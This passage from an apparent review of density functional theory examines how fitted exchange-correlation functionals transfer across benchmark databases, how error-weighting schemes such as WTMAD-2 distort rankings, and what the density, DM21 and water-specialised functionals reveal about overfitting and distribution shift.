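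For example, when the version with three coefficients is fitted to the 36 ionization energies in G21IP, a subset of GMTKN55, its mean error over all of GMTKN55 is 1.91 kcal/mol. Fitting the same coefficients to the whole database gives 1.84 kcal/mol. The ratio is (1.91 + 0.01) / (1.84 + 0.01) = 1.04, so the 36 ionization energies seem to be nearly as good a training set as all 1,505 energies of many kinds in the database.

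That conclusion does not hold when the form has seven coefficients instead of three. Fitting the seven-coefficient form to G21IP gives errors more than 1 kcal/mol above the lowest possible on three-quarters of the 34 subsets that exclude noncovalent interactions. The three-coefficient form had several physical conditions built into it, which supplied much of the constraint that the training data could not.

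The same thing happened across the larger families, where most ratios were close to 1 with a single coefficient and many were above 3 with seven. Gould and colleagues call this characteristic of overfitting, but overfitting to chance features of the training data can explain only a little of it. In a least-squares fit of seven coefficients to 194 independent barrier heights, the error should be about 4% larger on new barriers than on the fitted ones. Even if the 194 carried only as much information as 30 independent barriers, the figure would be about 27%. Ratios above 3 must come mostly from distribution shift, whose effect grows with extra coefficients because they let the fit adapt more closely to one family.

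Transfer can also work in only one direction. Functionals fitted to 243 reaction energies predicted barrier heights almost as well as functionals fitted to the barriers, but those fitted to barriers predicted reaction energies badly. For functionals with two coefficients, plotting the error for every combination shows why. The error on barriers changes little around its minimum, so somewhat wrong coefficients do little harm, while the error on reaction energies rises steeply. Good results on barriers are therefore weak evidence that a functional has the right coefficients for anything else.

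Transition metals were even harder. Their best coefficients were in a different region from those for organic chemistry, even in the two-coefficient form, and functionals fitted to metals did very poorly on organic molecules.

### Mindless molecules and a training set of 100

Gould and colleagues fitted their functionals to each of GMTKN55's 55 subsets in turn, and most of the fitted functionals did badly on the whole database. The clear exception was the one fitted to MB16-43, a set of 43 energies for breaking up artificial molecules that a computer had assembled at random. Quantum chemists call such molecules "mindless" because nobody designed them with a chemical idea in mind.

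For comparison, Gould and colleagues combined two conventional subsets into a "mindful" set of 48 reactions, all of them isomerizations or Diels–Alder reactions (a standard way of closing a ring of carbon atoms). Functionals fitted to the mindless set predicted the mindful reactions well. In the other direction, errors were up to six times the lowest possible. These are the mean errors, in kcal/mol, of the seven-coefficient form on five test sets:

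| Test set | Fitted to the test set itself | Fitted to T100 | Fitted to the mindless set | Fitted to the mindful set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomization energies (140) | 2.58 | 4.58 | 6.85 | 57.38 |
| Barrier heights (76) | 1.41 | 3.70 | 3.11 | 4.96 |
| Water clusters (27) | 0.08 | 0.82 | 4.82 | 6.08 |
| Isomerizations of large molecules (24) | 0.36 | 1.36 | 1.65 | 0.86 |
| Transition-metal barriers (50) | 1.21 | 4.83 | 5.75 | 4.37 |

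The mindful set gives the better result on isomerizations, which make up most of that set, and on transition-metal barriers, though the order reverses for the barriers if the double hybrid starts from r2SCAN. The mindful set's error on atomization energies is 57 kcal/mol, which is far too large to be useful in chemistry.

Gould and colleagues conclude that chemical intuition biases training data. They illustrate this with an imagined contest in which art students, drawing molecules from coloured spheres, produce better training data than chemistry students. The mindless set remained the better training data when they replaced the mindful set with other human-made sets and when they changed the underlying formula. But the two sets also differ in the kind of reaction. An isomerization compares two arrangements of the same atoms, so many of a functional's errors cancel and the data provide little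 information about the coefficients that cause them. Breaking a molecule up exposes those errors, regardless of who designed the molecule. The 140 atomization energies in the table are a conventional set of real molecules, yet this set ranked next to the mindless set as training data when Gould and colleagues repeated the exercise with other functional forms. The kind of reaction may therefore matter as much as the absence of human choice.

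Perdew, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Why Density Functionals Should Not Be Judged Primarily by Atomization Energies*, point out that functionals' errors on atomization energies do not correlate with their other errors. Most free atoms have unpaired electrons and most molecules do not, so errors in how a functional treats spin strongly affect atomization energies but hardly affect typical reactions. Atomization energies can still be good training data for fitting the coefficients within one functional form, but a ranking of different forms by these energies may mainly reflect how they treat spin.

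T100 is a set of 100 reactions that Gould and colleagues selected for its transferability. The candidate sets were subsets of 1,656 reactions, made up of GMTKN55 and 151 reactions involving transition metals.

1. They drew 1,000 random sets of 100 reactions, fitted the seven-coefficient form to each and averaged its transferability ratio over 58 subsets of the data.
2. They kept the 100 sets with the lowest averages as a breeding pool.
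3. They crossed the best set with another from the pool. The offspring kept every reaction that its parents shared and filled the remaining places at random from the rest of their reactions.
4. If the offspring had a lower average than the worst set in the pool, it replaced that set. They repeated this up to 2,000 times.
5. They ran the whole procedure until they had 20 finished sets, then chose one that transferred well with one, four and seven coefficients and covered many chemical elements.

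The seven-coefficient form did nearly as well on 910 organic reactions when fitted to T100 as when fitted to all 910. The same was true with a different underlying formula that was not used in the breeding. An older set of 100, chosen to reproduce GMTKN55's overall statistics, was also a better training set than single families of around 250 reactions.

The breeding adaptively selects among training sets, and the data that guided it include the data used to assess it. T100's good scores therefore show that 100 well-chosen reactions can stand in for a known database, but they are not evidence about chemistry outside it. The risk of a misleadingly good score is smaller than in a formula search, because the functional has only seven coefficients and no choice of their values can do better on the whole collection than a direct fit to it. Gould and colleagues say that T100 is no substitute for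 GMTKN55 in testing.

The table also shows that the ratio T can mislead when its denominator is small. With T100 as the training set, T is 9.2 for water clusters and 1.8 for atomization energies, but the excess error is smaller for the clusters (0.74 kcal/mol) than for the atomization energies (2.00 kcal/mol). Seven coefficients can fit the 27 similar cluster energies very closely, which makes the denominator tiny. They could fit a set of six energies exactly. Gould and colleagues raised the offset to as much as 1 kcal/mol when they compared small subsets, and they also report the difference between the two errors.

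### Removing points from a large database

A cross-family test depends on which families the database contains, even when the database is large. Weymuth and Reiher (2022), in *The transferability limits of static benchmarks*, recomputed functionals' errors on MGCDB84 after leaving out parts of it. They used the unweighted root-mean-square error over 4,986 points.

The first test left out one point at a time. For PBE, a functional with no coefficients fitted to molecules, almost every removal left the error at about 7.1 kcal/mol, but removing the total energy of an argon atom lowered it to 6.9. PBE's error for that point is 122 kcal/mol. This is only 0.04% of the atom's energy, but its square makes up about 6% of PBE's total squared error over the whole database. For B97M-rV, a close variant of B97M-V with an overall error of 3.1 kcal/mol, leaving out the same point lowered the error by 6%.

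Leaving out the ten points with the largest errors lowered PBE's error by 17% and B97M-rV's by 31%. Those ten points, 0.2% of the database, therefore contribute about half of B97M-rV's squared error. Subsets also contributed unevenly. Leaving out the 18 atomic energies lowered PBE's error by about 15%, while leaving out a subset of 505 bond-rearrangement energies changed it by less than 1%.

The functionals' rankings also changed when Weymuth and Reiher removed the ten points on which PBE does worst. PBE itself rose only from 164th to 161st. B97M-rV rose from 31st to 10th and LC-VV10 from 150th to 93rd, while SOGGA11-X fell from 44th to 64th.

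Weymuth and Reiher removed the worst points on purpose, so their results show how far an average can move, not how far it would usually move by chance. They accept that no rigorous study could drop its largest errors, but argue that the compilers of a database may have done something similar by accident, because reliable reference values are often hard to get for molecules that are difficult for density functionals. Their unweighted measure also exaggerates the problem for developers, who normally give total atomic energies far less weight.

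They also object to weights, because somebody who needs atomization energies wants to know the actual error in those energies, not a scaled one. That is a fair objection to using a weighted average as an error bar, but it does not resolve how a developer should choose one functional for many purposes. They propose that users compute accurate reference values for some of the molecules under study, add more as the study proceeds, and train a model to estimate the error, with its uncertainty, for the rest.

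### When the error measure becomes the target

Developers who choose a model by its weighted average error are tuning to the weights as well as the data. In GMTKN55's WTMAD-2, each subset's weight is its number of points divided by its average energy, which is meant to make errors on large and small energies comparable.

Bryenton and Johnson (2025), in *WTMAD-4*, found that it does not, because a functional's errors are not proportional to the energies. They averaged the errors of 19 functionals with few fitted parameters and worked out how much each subset contributes to the total. Two subsets show the problem:

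| Subset | Points | Average energy | Typical error | Points × error ÷ energy | Share of WTMAD-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BH76 (barrier heights) | 76 | 18.61 | 4.81 | 19.6 | 10.26% |
| IL16 (pairs of oppositely charged ions) | 16 | 109.04 | 0.59 | 0.087 | 0.05% |

The ions in IL16 attract each other strongly, but functionals describe that attraction well, so dividing the error by the energy leaves the subset with almost no effect on the overall score. A developer could double the error on IL16 and make up for it by reducing the error on BH76 by half a percent.

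An earlier revision, WTMAD-3, was meant to limit the influence of large subsets by counting at most 15 points from each. Bryenton and Johnson report that BH76's share would still be 9.86%. But the formula they print counts small subsets as 15 points instead of capping large ones, and their figures match that formula. With the intended cap, BH76's share would be about 4%. IL16's would still be less than 0.1%, so their main criticism still holds.

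Bryenton and Johnson's replacement for WTMAD-2, called WTMAD-4, multiplies the error of each of the 55 subsets by a fixed weight and averages the results. The weights range from 0.5 to 50 and are based on the size of typical errors, so that each subset contributes roughly 1–3% of the total. This is similar to the normalized error ratio of GSCDB137. Bryenton and Johnson also raised the weights of six subsets and lowered those of two at their discretion. Over 135 functionals, the most influential subset typically counts 15 times as much as the least influential, compared with 318 times under WTMAD-2.

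Bryenton and Johnson then looked at XYG8, a double hybrid whose developers had fitted its eight parameters by minimizing WTMAD-2. It ranks third by that measure and sixteenth by WTMAD-4. It does poorly on double-ionization energies, shapes of the carbon cage C₆₀, water clusters and the mindless molecules, among others, all of which had little weight in WTMAD-2. Bryenton and Johnson see overfitting to BH76 and cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a score stops being a reliable guide to quality once people aim for a good score. They think the warning applies especially to AI-guided development of functionals.

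The example is weaker than the change of rank suggests, because the functionals from fifth to sixteenth place by WTMAD-4 are all between 2.50 and 2.54 kcal/mol. XYG8 led a rival, ωDSD-PBEP86-D4, by 11% on the measure it was fitted to and trails it by 2% on the new one. A functional can also lose that much ground to a rival without any tuning. Two versions of LC-ωPBE, which nobody fitted to GMTKN55, are level by WTMAD-2 at 5.31 and 5.32, but the first is 12% worse by WTMAD-4. Like XYG8, it has low errors on BH76 and high errors on subsets to which WTMAD-2 gives almost no weight. DH24, whose developers also fitted it to GMTKN55, comes first on both measures.

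Refitting one form to each measure in turn separates the effect of tuning from the effect of the form. Gould and colleagues did this with plain MAD and WTMAD-2. For their double hybrids, fitting to one measure never raised the other by more than 1% above its minimum. With so few coefficients, the measure used for fitting seems to matter little for the overall score. This result is not evidence about searches over billions of forms, and errors on a small subset can grow a lot while the average barely changes.

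### Good energies from poor densities

The exact functional would give both the right energy and the right electron density. Developers fit functionals almost entirely to energies, so they have usually not used the density to fit or choose them. Checking the density might therefore reveal a functional whose energies are good because its errors cancel.

Medvedev, Bushmarinov and colleagues (2017), in *Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional*, made this check on 128 functionals. For 14 atoms and ions, they compared each functional's density, and the density's slope and curvature, with accurate coupled-cluster results. Medvedev later summarized the finding: densities improved until the early 2000s, when flexible forms designed for fitting reversed the trend. A press release, *Studies of electron density lead to discovery of disturbing trends* (2017), said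 that the offending methods "yield 'good' energies from 'bad' densities" and probably had internal problems.

Objections came quickly. Lehtola (2017), in *interesting article in Science on DFT*, a post to a chemists' mailing list, suggested a less catchy summary: the Minnesota functionals fail to reproduce the densities of small atoms and cations. Kepp (2017), in *Comment on "Density functional theory is straying from the path"*, noted that nearly all of the nine functionals off the path came from one research group and from 2011–2012. The only two functionals from 2014–2015 were on the path.

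Kepp mainly objected to the choice of systems. Ten of the 14 had a charge between +3 and +8, and removing that many electrons takes far more energy than ordinary chemistry supplies. Six had only two electrons left. Hartree–Fock theory, which omits correlation, gives almost exact densities for those six, and its average error nearly doubles when they are excluded. The selection therefore favoured functionals with a good deal of exact exchange. Medvedev and colleagues had also taken their energy errors from general collections of molecules, so they never compared energies and densities for the same systems.

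Kepp made that comparison by calculating the energy needed to remove two electrons from ions of six elements, from boron to neon. For most functionals, the error in the energy grew along with the error in the density. M06-2X, which Medvedev and colleagues had ranked very low, gave distinctly more accurate energies than most, and its energy error grew only slowly as its density got worse. Kepp took this as a point in its favour, but Medvedev and colleagues were worried about this same pattern, in which the energy stays accurate while the density gets worse.

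Part of the dispute turns on how much a wrong density matters for the energy. A functional's energy error has two parts:

total error = functional-driven error + density-driven error

The functional-driven error is the error that remains when a functional uses the exact density, and the density-driven error is the further change when it uses its own density. Sim, Song and Burke (2018), in *Quantifying Density Errors in DFT*, found that the functional-driven part dominates in most calculations, including all those of Medvedev and colleagues. In a follow-up, *Energy vs. density on paths toward more exact density functionals* (2017), Kepp estimated the density-driven part for the disputed ions at under 4 kJ/mol (about 1 kcal/mol). The density matters more for electron affinities, reaction barriers, stretched bonds between unlike atoms, and ions and radicals in solution. The two parts can also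 cancel. In one of Sim and colleagues' examples, PBE has almost no total error only because two sizeable errors have opposite signs.

It is also unclear what makes one density better than another, because a density is a function rather than a single number. *Seven Useful Questions in Density Functional Theory* (2022) gives an example for the helium atom. The M06 density crosses the exact density at four distances from the nucleus, and the PBE density at three. Either would look perfect if its error were measured only at its own crossing points. Such a measure would be contrived, but the choice between density, slope and curvature also changed the ranking of M06-2X.

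Chen, Truhlar and He (2026), in *Density Constraints Overcome the Energy–Density Trade-Off in Exchange-Correlation Functionals*, have since provided better data on whether the problem is confined to unusual ions. Truhlar and He helped develop MN15, one of the Minnesota functionals. On 98 molecules, MN15 has an average density error of 10.17 in the paper's units, compared with 0.59 for PBE0, which has no fitted parameters. So for MN15 the problem is not confined to highly charged ions. M06-2X does better than PBE0 on the same molecules (0.33) but worse on 145 other species (2.33 against 1.35). The error measure squares the difference in density at every point in space, so it probably reflects mostly the dense regions near the nuclei.

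ωB97M-V also scores 1.35 on the 145 species, the same as PBE0. Its developers chose it from about 10 billion fits using energies and a few bond lengths, and its densities are as good as those of a functional that nobody fitted. Intensive selection on energies does not have to ruin the density.

### Training on energies alone or with densities

Existing functionals differ in too many other ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of fitting only to energies, so Chen and colleagues trained each of two neural networks twice. One network corrects PBE and the other corrects SCAN, a more elaborate functional that uses the electrons' kinetic energy. Each has about 2,300 parameters. The energy-only version of each network learned from four atomization energies and two ionization energies. The other version also learned from the accurate densities of 11 atoms, ions and two-atom molecules.

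To train on densities with little computation, they start from orbitals that reproduce the accurate density. They then use one calculation to predict how far the functional would shift the density from the accurate one, and penalize that shift in training.

| Functional | Error on 103 atomization energies (kcal/mol) | Density error on 98 molecules |
|---|---|---|
| PBE | 14.6 | 1.8 |
| PBE + network, energies only | 11.6 | 2.3 |
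| PBE + network, energies and densities | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| SCAN | 3.7 | 0.64 |
| SCAN + network, energies only | 7.1 | 0.75 |
| SCAN + network, energies and densities | 3.3 | 0.29 |

Training on energies alone made both densities worse, as Medvedev and colleagues would have predicted. For SCAN, it also nearly doubled the error on atomization energies. Adding densities helped most on unfamiliar chemistry. For molecules with a kind of bond absent from the training data, it cut the SCAN network's error from 9.1 to 2.5 kcal/mol.

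This is good evidence that the training target affects transferability, since the functional form and the training energies were the same. It is less clear that accurate densities are the reason. Six energies leave a network with 2,300 parameters almost unconstrained, while a density supplies information at every point in space, so a few hundred more energies might have helped too. The density terms also repair a flaw in the energy-only training. The program fits the energies with the orbitals held fixed, and part of the improvement is lost when the finished functional is used self-consistently to compute its own density. Chen and colleagues consider this a likely cause of the poor energy-only results.

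They also applied the method at a realistic scale, keeping MN15's form and refitting its 59 linear parameters to 1,500 reaction energies from 25 sets in GSCDB137, while limiting the predicted density error on 98 molecules. The result, DCH-D4, has a mean NER of 0.96 on 19 sets left out of the fit, compared with 1.76 for MN15. Its density error on the 145 other species is 1.19, 22 times lower than MN15's. It also predicts dipole moments and polarizabilities better than MN15, although neither was used in the fit.

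The improvement cannot be attributed to the density limit alone, because the training data, the dispersion term and a rule that keeps the coefficients smooth changed at the same time. When Chen and colleagues halved the limit and changed nothing else, the density error on the 98 molecules fell by more than half and the NER for dipole moments fell from 1.075 to 1.000, but accuracy on the training energies worsened, with their NER rising by 9%.

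DCH-D4's lead over ωB97M-V in mean NER shrinks from 9% on the training sets to 2% on the held-out ones. Even that comparison may favour DCH-D4 slightly, because its fit minimized a balanced average of normalized errors, which closely resembles the measure used to compare the two. ωB97M-V was fitted with quite different weights.

### Functionals meant for one substance

A poor result outside the family used for fitting counts against a functional only if people intend to use it there. In *Overfitting by design*, Alaa El-Din, v. Strachwitz and colleagues (2026) gave up generality to describe water. They added a small neural network to the simplest kind of functional, which uses only the density at each point.

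They trained the network on five shapes of a single water molecule and used three more for validation. On the remaining 112 shapes, its average errors in atomization, ionization and total energy were all below 1 kcal/mol, lower than those of the more elaborate functionals PBE and B3LYP. They use "overfitting" in their title to mean specialization. The 112 shapes are a fair test of the functional for its intended purpose, because they are also shapes of a water molecule and played no part in fitting or choosing the functional.

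To extend the network beyond single molecules, they trained it a little further on the binding energy of two water molecules, then tested it on the other 26 entries of GMTKN55's water set. After extrapolation to a complete description of the orbitals, it came second overall to PBE, which is about as accurate on this set as several more modern functionals. It came first on the neutral clusters, which have up to 20 molecules, and its error per molecule did not grow with cluster size. A network trained only on the two-molecule energy, without the earlier training on the single water molecule, was the worst of all the functionals they compared.

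The network's errors came mainly from water clusters with an extra or missing proton, which were not in its training data. For groups of six water molecules, it was the only functional tested that captured the energy differences between eight arrangements, but it underestimated the strength of interactions within pairs and triples of molecules. Alaa El-Din and colleagues infer that most of its advantage over B3LYP and the simplest functionals on these groups comes from describing the individual molecules better.

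A specialist functional therefore also needs to be checked across families of data, over the range of conditions its users will meet. Gould and colleagues found that even different sets of barrier heights transfer poorly to one another, so a functional fitted to barrier heights may be reliable only for the kinds of barrier in its training data.

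## Fitted scientific models tested on data that came later

Reference values that appear after developers have frozen a model cannot have influenced which candidate they chose. If the later data are of the same kind as the earlier data, the model's expected error on them is its true error, however many candidates the developers compared, including any they tried and dropped without recording.

New collections often reuse molecules from older ones, so a later publication date does not by itself make test data independent of the training data. Distribution shift is the more common problem, because researchers tend to measure or calculate what earlier collections lacked.

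Nuclear masses illustrate the problem. A classic formula treats a nucleus of Z protons and N neutrons, A particles in all, as a drop of liquid with binding energy

B = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃Z²/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + a small pairing term

Physicists fit the coefficients of a nuclear mass formula to measured masses. Nuclei measured after the fit cannot have affected it, but experimenters began with stable and long-lived nuclei, so the later ones tend to have less balanced proportions of neutrons and protons. A machine-learned correction, which learns the formula's remaining errors from nearby nuclei, has fewer neighbours to learn from for these later nuclei. The error on later masses can therefore reflect extrapolation as well as overfitting from model selection. Scoring the same model on randomly withheld nuclei would help separate the two, because selection should raise the error on both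 groups and extrapolation only on the later one.

Chemists can separate these causes in a similar way by comparing a fitted functional with an unfitted one on old and new data of the same kind. If the fitted functional keeps its lead on the new data, neither selection nor an overly close fit can explain much of that lead. If the lead shrinks, either could be responsible, and chemists need the separate training and validation errors to distinguish them. If the lead shrinks only on new kinds of data, distribution shift is the more likely cause.

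### Older functionals on GSCDB137

GSCDB137 allows this comparison for functionals developed on the older databases. Liang and Head-Gordon give these mean NERs, the last three columns being kinds of data that the older databases lacked:

| Functional | Barriers | Thermochemistry | Weak interactions between molecules | Weak interactions within molecules | Transition metals | Electric fields | Frequencies |
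|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ωB97M-V | 1.06 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.81 | 0.92 |
| ωB97X-V | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| CF22D | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.98 | 2.86 |
| MN15 | 1.37 | 1.78 | 2.28 | 3.58 | 1.10 | 1.54 | 1.76 |
| M08-HX | 1.26 | 1.54 | 2.23 | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| M06-2X | 1.54 | 1.55 | 2.42 | 2.02 | 2.27 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| B3LYP | 3.01 | 2.05 | 1.76 | 1.89 | 1.39 | 2.07 | 1.06 |
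| PBE0 | 2.98 | 2.23 | 2.57 | 1.55 | 1.24 | 1.57 | 0.72 |

PBE0 is a suitable baseline because nobody fitted its formula to molecules. ωB97M-V's error is 64% lower than PBE0's on barriers and 50% lower on thermochemistry, but only 4% lower on transition metals. Its error is 15% higher than PBE0's on electric fields and 28% higher on frequencies.

Liang and Head-Gordon say that the electric-field results reinforce their concern that ωB97M-V and CF22D overfit energy-based training sets. The table supports this only weakly, because B3LYP, which has three fitted parameters, does worse on electric fields than either of them, and M06-2X, which has 29, does best. How closely developers fitted a functional to energies does not predict how well it does on electric fields. Distribution shift would be enough to explain the change, since energies and field responses are different properties.

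The frequency column is also weak evidence, because it comes from a single set of 275 vibrations in small pairs of molecules. In an earlier benchmark by the same group, PBE0 was best for such pairs, but B3LYP was best for vibrations of ordinary chemical bonds.

The compilers' decisions about what to leave out can matter too. They moved three electric-field points out of the benchmark and into a separate set after finding that ωB97M-V had large errors on them with one basis set. The errors disappeared with a different basis set, so there was a technical reason for moving them. But the decision depended on the results of a functional under test, which Head-Gordon had helped to develop.

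The thermochemistry column mixes old and new data. On the 36 sets inherited from the older collections, ωB97M-V has a mean NER of 1.00 and PBE0 2.34, a lead of 57%. On the eight added sets the figures are 1.59 and 1.73, a lead of only 8%. That looks like severe overfitting until one compares sets of the same kind:

| Kind of data | Inherited set (entries) | ωB97M-V's error relative to PBE0 | Added set (entries) | Relative error there |
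|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier heights | BH46 (46) | 68% lower | BH876 (876) | 69% lower |
| Ionization energies | G21IP (36) | 16% lower | IP30 (30) | 18% lower |
| Electron affinities | G21EA (25) | 48% lower | EA50 (50) | 28% lower |
| Hydrogen-bonded molecules | HB49 (49) | 71% lower | HB262 (262) | 46% lower |
| Hydrogen bonds to ions | HW6F (6) | 93% lower | IHB100 (100) | 73% lower |
| Total energies of atoms | AE18 (18) | 87% lower | AE11 (11) | 10% lower |

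The barrier heights are the best evidence in the table. Mardirossian and Head-Gordon used the older barriers to help choose ωB97M-V, yet its lead over PBE0 is just as large on the 876 new ones, from up to 449 different reactions, so selection can have contributed very little to it. The same is true of ionization energies. Much of the apparent collapse of the lead in thermochemistry occurs because the added sets consist largely of ionization energies, electron affinities and heavier elements, on which PBE0 was never so far behind.

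ωB97M-V did lose ground on electron affinities and both kinds of hydrogen bond. Liang and Head-Gordon suspect overfitting in its very low errors for ions surrounded by water. The suspicion is reasonable, since its developers gave weak binding some of the largest weights. But HW6F consists of one fluoride ion with up to six water molecules, whereas IHB100 covers pairs containing carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. The comparison cannot separate too close a fit from a change in chemistry.

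Liang and Head-Gordon included AE11, the total energies of eleven atoms from argon to radon, as a test for overfitting. ωB97M-V's NER rises from 1.07 on the 18 lightest atoms to 3.15 on AE11. PBE0 scores 3.50 on AE11, so a high score there is not by itself a sign of overfitting, but the loss of nearly all of ωB97M-V's lead is informative. MGCDB84 contains the 18 lighter atoms, and coefficients that describe their inner electrons well may not suit the far denser inner shells of xenon or radon. Extrapolation beyond the fitted range best explains the drop in accuracy, and a close fit to the light atoms makes it steeper.

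### The Minnesota functionals and CF22D

The Minnesota functionals, from Donald Truhlar's group, are mostly accurate enough on familiar kinds of data to justify their many parameters. M06-2X's error is 48% lower than PBE0's on barriers and 30% lower on thermochemistry, but 83% higher on transition metals.

Luck in selection could not plausibly produce a reversal that large. M06-2X's developers intended it for main-group chemistry, and M08-HX, a functional of similar design, does almost as badly on metals. The later MN15 does better on metals than PBE0. The failure therefore comes from what each functional was built to describe, not from having many parameters generally.

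Other tests on metals suggest that the advantage of newer functionals does not carry over reliably. *Predicting Ligand-Dissociation Energies of 3d Coordination Complexes with Auxiliary-Field Quantum Monte Carlo* (2020) compared functionals on the energy needed to remove a group of atoms from a metal complex. M06, ωB97X-V and a double hybrid had substantially larger average errors than older functionals, and B3LYP and B97 did best. According to the study, developers had rarely fitted functionals to such data because they distrusted the experimental values. In GSCDB137, by contrast, ωB97X-V is slightly better than B3LYP on transition metals (1.27 against 1.39). The ranking seems to depend on which metal compounds a test includes.

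MN15's main weakness is in attractions within and between molecules. Its NER for attractions within molecules is 3.58, more than twice PBE0's. MN15-L, a related functional without exact exchange, has NERs above 7 in both categories. In an extreme case described by Bryenton and Johnson, MN15-L overestimates the attraction in six pairs of alkane molecules by 3.88 kcal/mol on average, roughly doubling attractions that are typically about 3.7 kcal/mol.

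Part of this error may come from the standard dispersion correction that both tests add to functionals that lack one. Bryenton and Johnson point out that M06, MN15 and MN15-L already imitate dispersion between molecules at normal distances, though not further apart. Adding the correction can therefore count some of the attraction twice, and it did not improve the overall GMTKN55 results of these three functionals. The poor scores are for the functional and correction together, and the data do not show how much of the error the functional would have alone.

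CF22D, which inherited MN15's form, has an NER of 1.25 within molecules, about a third of MN15's, and 1.41 between molecules. Liang and Head-Gordon attribute the improvement to more varied training data on weak interactions and isomers. If they are right, narrow training data caused MN15's poor result, since nearly the same formula can do much better. CF22D is recent enough that its developers may have used some of the sets added to GSCDB137, so its good scores there are not a clean test on later data.

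Large complexes give a very different result. In their 2026 comparison of COACH with other functionals, Liang and Head-Gordon tested two sets of big molecules held together by weak attractions. They scaled each error so that PBE0 with its dispersion correction scores 1:

| Functional | Relative error on large complexes |
|---|---|
| COACH | 0.74 |
| ωB97M-V with a three-body correction | 0.93 |
| PBE0 with dispersion correction | 1.00 |
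| B3LYP with dispersion correction | 2.84 |
| ωB97M-V without a three-body correction | 3.32 |
| CF22D | 4.63 |

On the smaller complexes in GSCDB137, CF22D's error was 45% lower than PBE0's, but on the large ones it was 4.6 times as high. A possible cause is that dispersion between two atoms changes slightly when a third is nearby. The effect is minor in a small complex, but a large complex has so many groups of three atoms that the contributions add up. The two rows for ωB97M-V show that leaving out the term for this effect more than triples its error, with all its fitted coefficients unchanged.

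Liang and Head-Gordon gave the other functionals a three-body correction but left CF22D's own dispersion term unchanged. A fair comparison might therefore be with ωB97M-V's 3.32, which makes CF22D about 40% worse instead of five times worse. PBE0 is also a demanding standard on these complexes, as B3LYP's 2.84 shows. The increase in molecular size, a form of distribution shift, probably explains most of CF22D's failure. The remaining 40% could come from its many parameters or its particular dispersion term, and the comparison includes no version of CF22D that would separate these two causes.

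Some changes in rank between the databases come from how errors are weighted rather than from the new data. M06-2X does better than an older functional, PW6B95, on GMTKN55 under WTMAD-2 and slightly worse on GSCDB137, but it also does worse on GMTKN55 under Bryenton and Johnson's WTMAD-4.

### DM21 and stretched bonds

DM21, a neural-network density functional that Google DeepMind published in 2021, led to a dispute about how different test data must be from training data. Its developers wanted to correct a well-known failure of density functionals. When H₂⁺, which has one electron, comes apart evenly, each nucleus is left with half an electron. The correct energy of an atom with half an electron is midway between its energies with none and with one. Most functionals give too low a value, so their energies for stretched bonds are badly wrong. Stretched H₂ causes a similar problem with spin,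 because each atom ends up with half an electron of each spin.

DeepMind's researchers trained DM21 on 1,161 energies of ordinary molecules and reactions and 1,074 energies of such fractional atoms. They then tested it on how the energies of 11 two-atom molecules and ions change as the atoms move apart, and it was much more accurate than four established functionals. DM21m, a version trained without the fractional atoms, did much worse than DM21 on this test but slightly better on GMTKN55 and another collection of ordinary molecules.

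Gerasimov, Losev and colleagues (2022), in *Comment on “Pushing the frontiers of density functionals”*, objected that the bond-breaking test was too close to the training data. At large distances, a stretched molecule is practically the same as two separate fractional atoms, and the training set contained those atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that about half of the test implicitly overlaps with the training set. No molecule appears in both under the same name, so a search for duplicates would not reveal the overlap.

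Gerasimov and colleagues also examined DeepMind's other evidence. In one rearrangement of the small molecule bicyclobutane, DM21 was more accurate than DM21m on two of the possible routes, but the two were about equally accurate on the routes where fractional-electron effects should matter most. For a compressed chain of 24 hydrogen atoms, they could not get DM21 to produce a stable result.

In *Response to Comment on “Pushing the frontiers of density functionals”* (2022), DeepMind's researchers rejected the criticisms as either incorrect or irrelevant to the original paper's main conclusions and to DM21's general quality.

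If the aim was to impose a known physical limit through training data, good behaviour at that limit shows that the method worked. It is still weak evidence of generalization, because the training data contained the answer. A GMTKN55 subset of four stretched ions, only two of which also appear in the bond-breaking test, does favour DeepMind. DM21 was more accurate than DM21m on all four, although its errors grew with distance. The most decisive test would be the middle of each curve, where the bond is neither intact nor fully broken. Zhao, Gould and Vuckovic (2024) note in *Deep Mind 21 functional does not extrapolate to transition metal chemistry* that DM21 has difficulties at those distances. The high bond-breaking score therefore seems to be due in good part to leakage, or at least to very close resemblance between the training and test data. Nothing in the dispute suggests that it came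 from luck in selecting the network.

Transition metals were a clearer test, since DM21's developers had trained it on main-group chemistry. Zhao and colleagues used 117 reactions and compared DM21 with B3LYP. A density functional calculation normally repeats itself, using each density to compute the next, until the result stops changing. DM21 never settled for 34 of the 117 reactions. These are the average errors, in kcal/mol, on the other 83:

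| Reactions | DM21 converged | B3LYP error | DM21 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers of metal complexes | 27 of 40 | 1.61 | 1.81 |
| Splitting two-atom molecules | 39 of 60 | 6.41 | 6.59 |
| Reactions of metal–organic compounds | 17 of 17 | 5.31 | 3.70 |

When DM21 converges, it is about as accurate as B3LYP, and more accurate on the metal–organic reactions. But scoring only the converged cases leaves out DM21's worst failures and makes the test easier. B3LYP's error is 2.43 on all 40 barriers but 1.61 on the 27 where DM21 converged, so DM21 tended to fail on barriers that were also harder for B3LYP.

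Zhao and colleagues could still estimate DM21's energies for the missing reactions by using B3LYP's densities. DM21 then had an error of 1.62 on all 40 barriers, compared with 2.43 for B3LYP. On all 60 two-atom molecules, its error was 6.88, compared with 6.00 for B3LYP. The learned energies are therefore often reasonable even where the functional is unusable by itself.

DM21 converged for calcium oxide and for all 152 atoms and molecules in a standard main-group set, but it failed to converge for most compounds of vanadium and chromium, including chromium oxide. B3LYP converged for every atom and two-atom molecule in the metal set. Zhao and colleagues also tried minimizing the energy directly, which should work for any sufficiently smooth functional, but DM21's energy for chromium oxide jumped by about a hundred times its usual error.

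They infer that the network is close to discontinuous for combinations of inputs that its training data did not cover. This is distribution shift, made worse because the model is flexible and unconstrained outside its training range. An energy test on held-out main-group molecules could not have revealed the problem, no matter how carefully DeepMind's researchers kept that test separate.

### Outside tests of Skala

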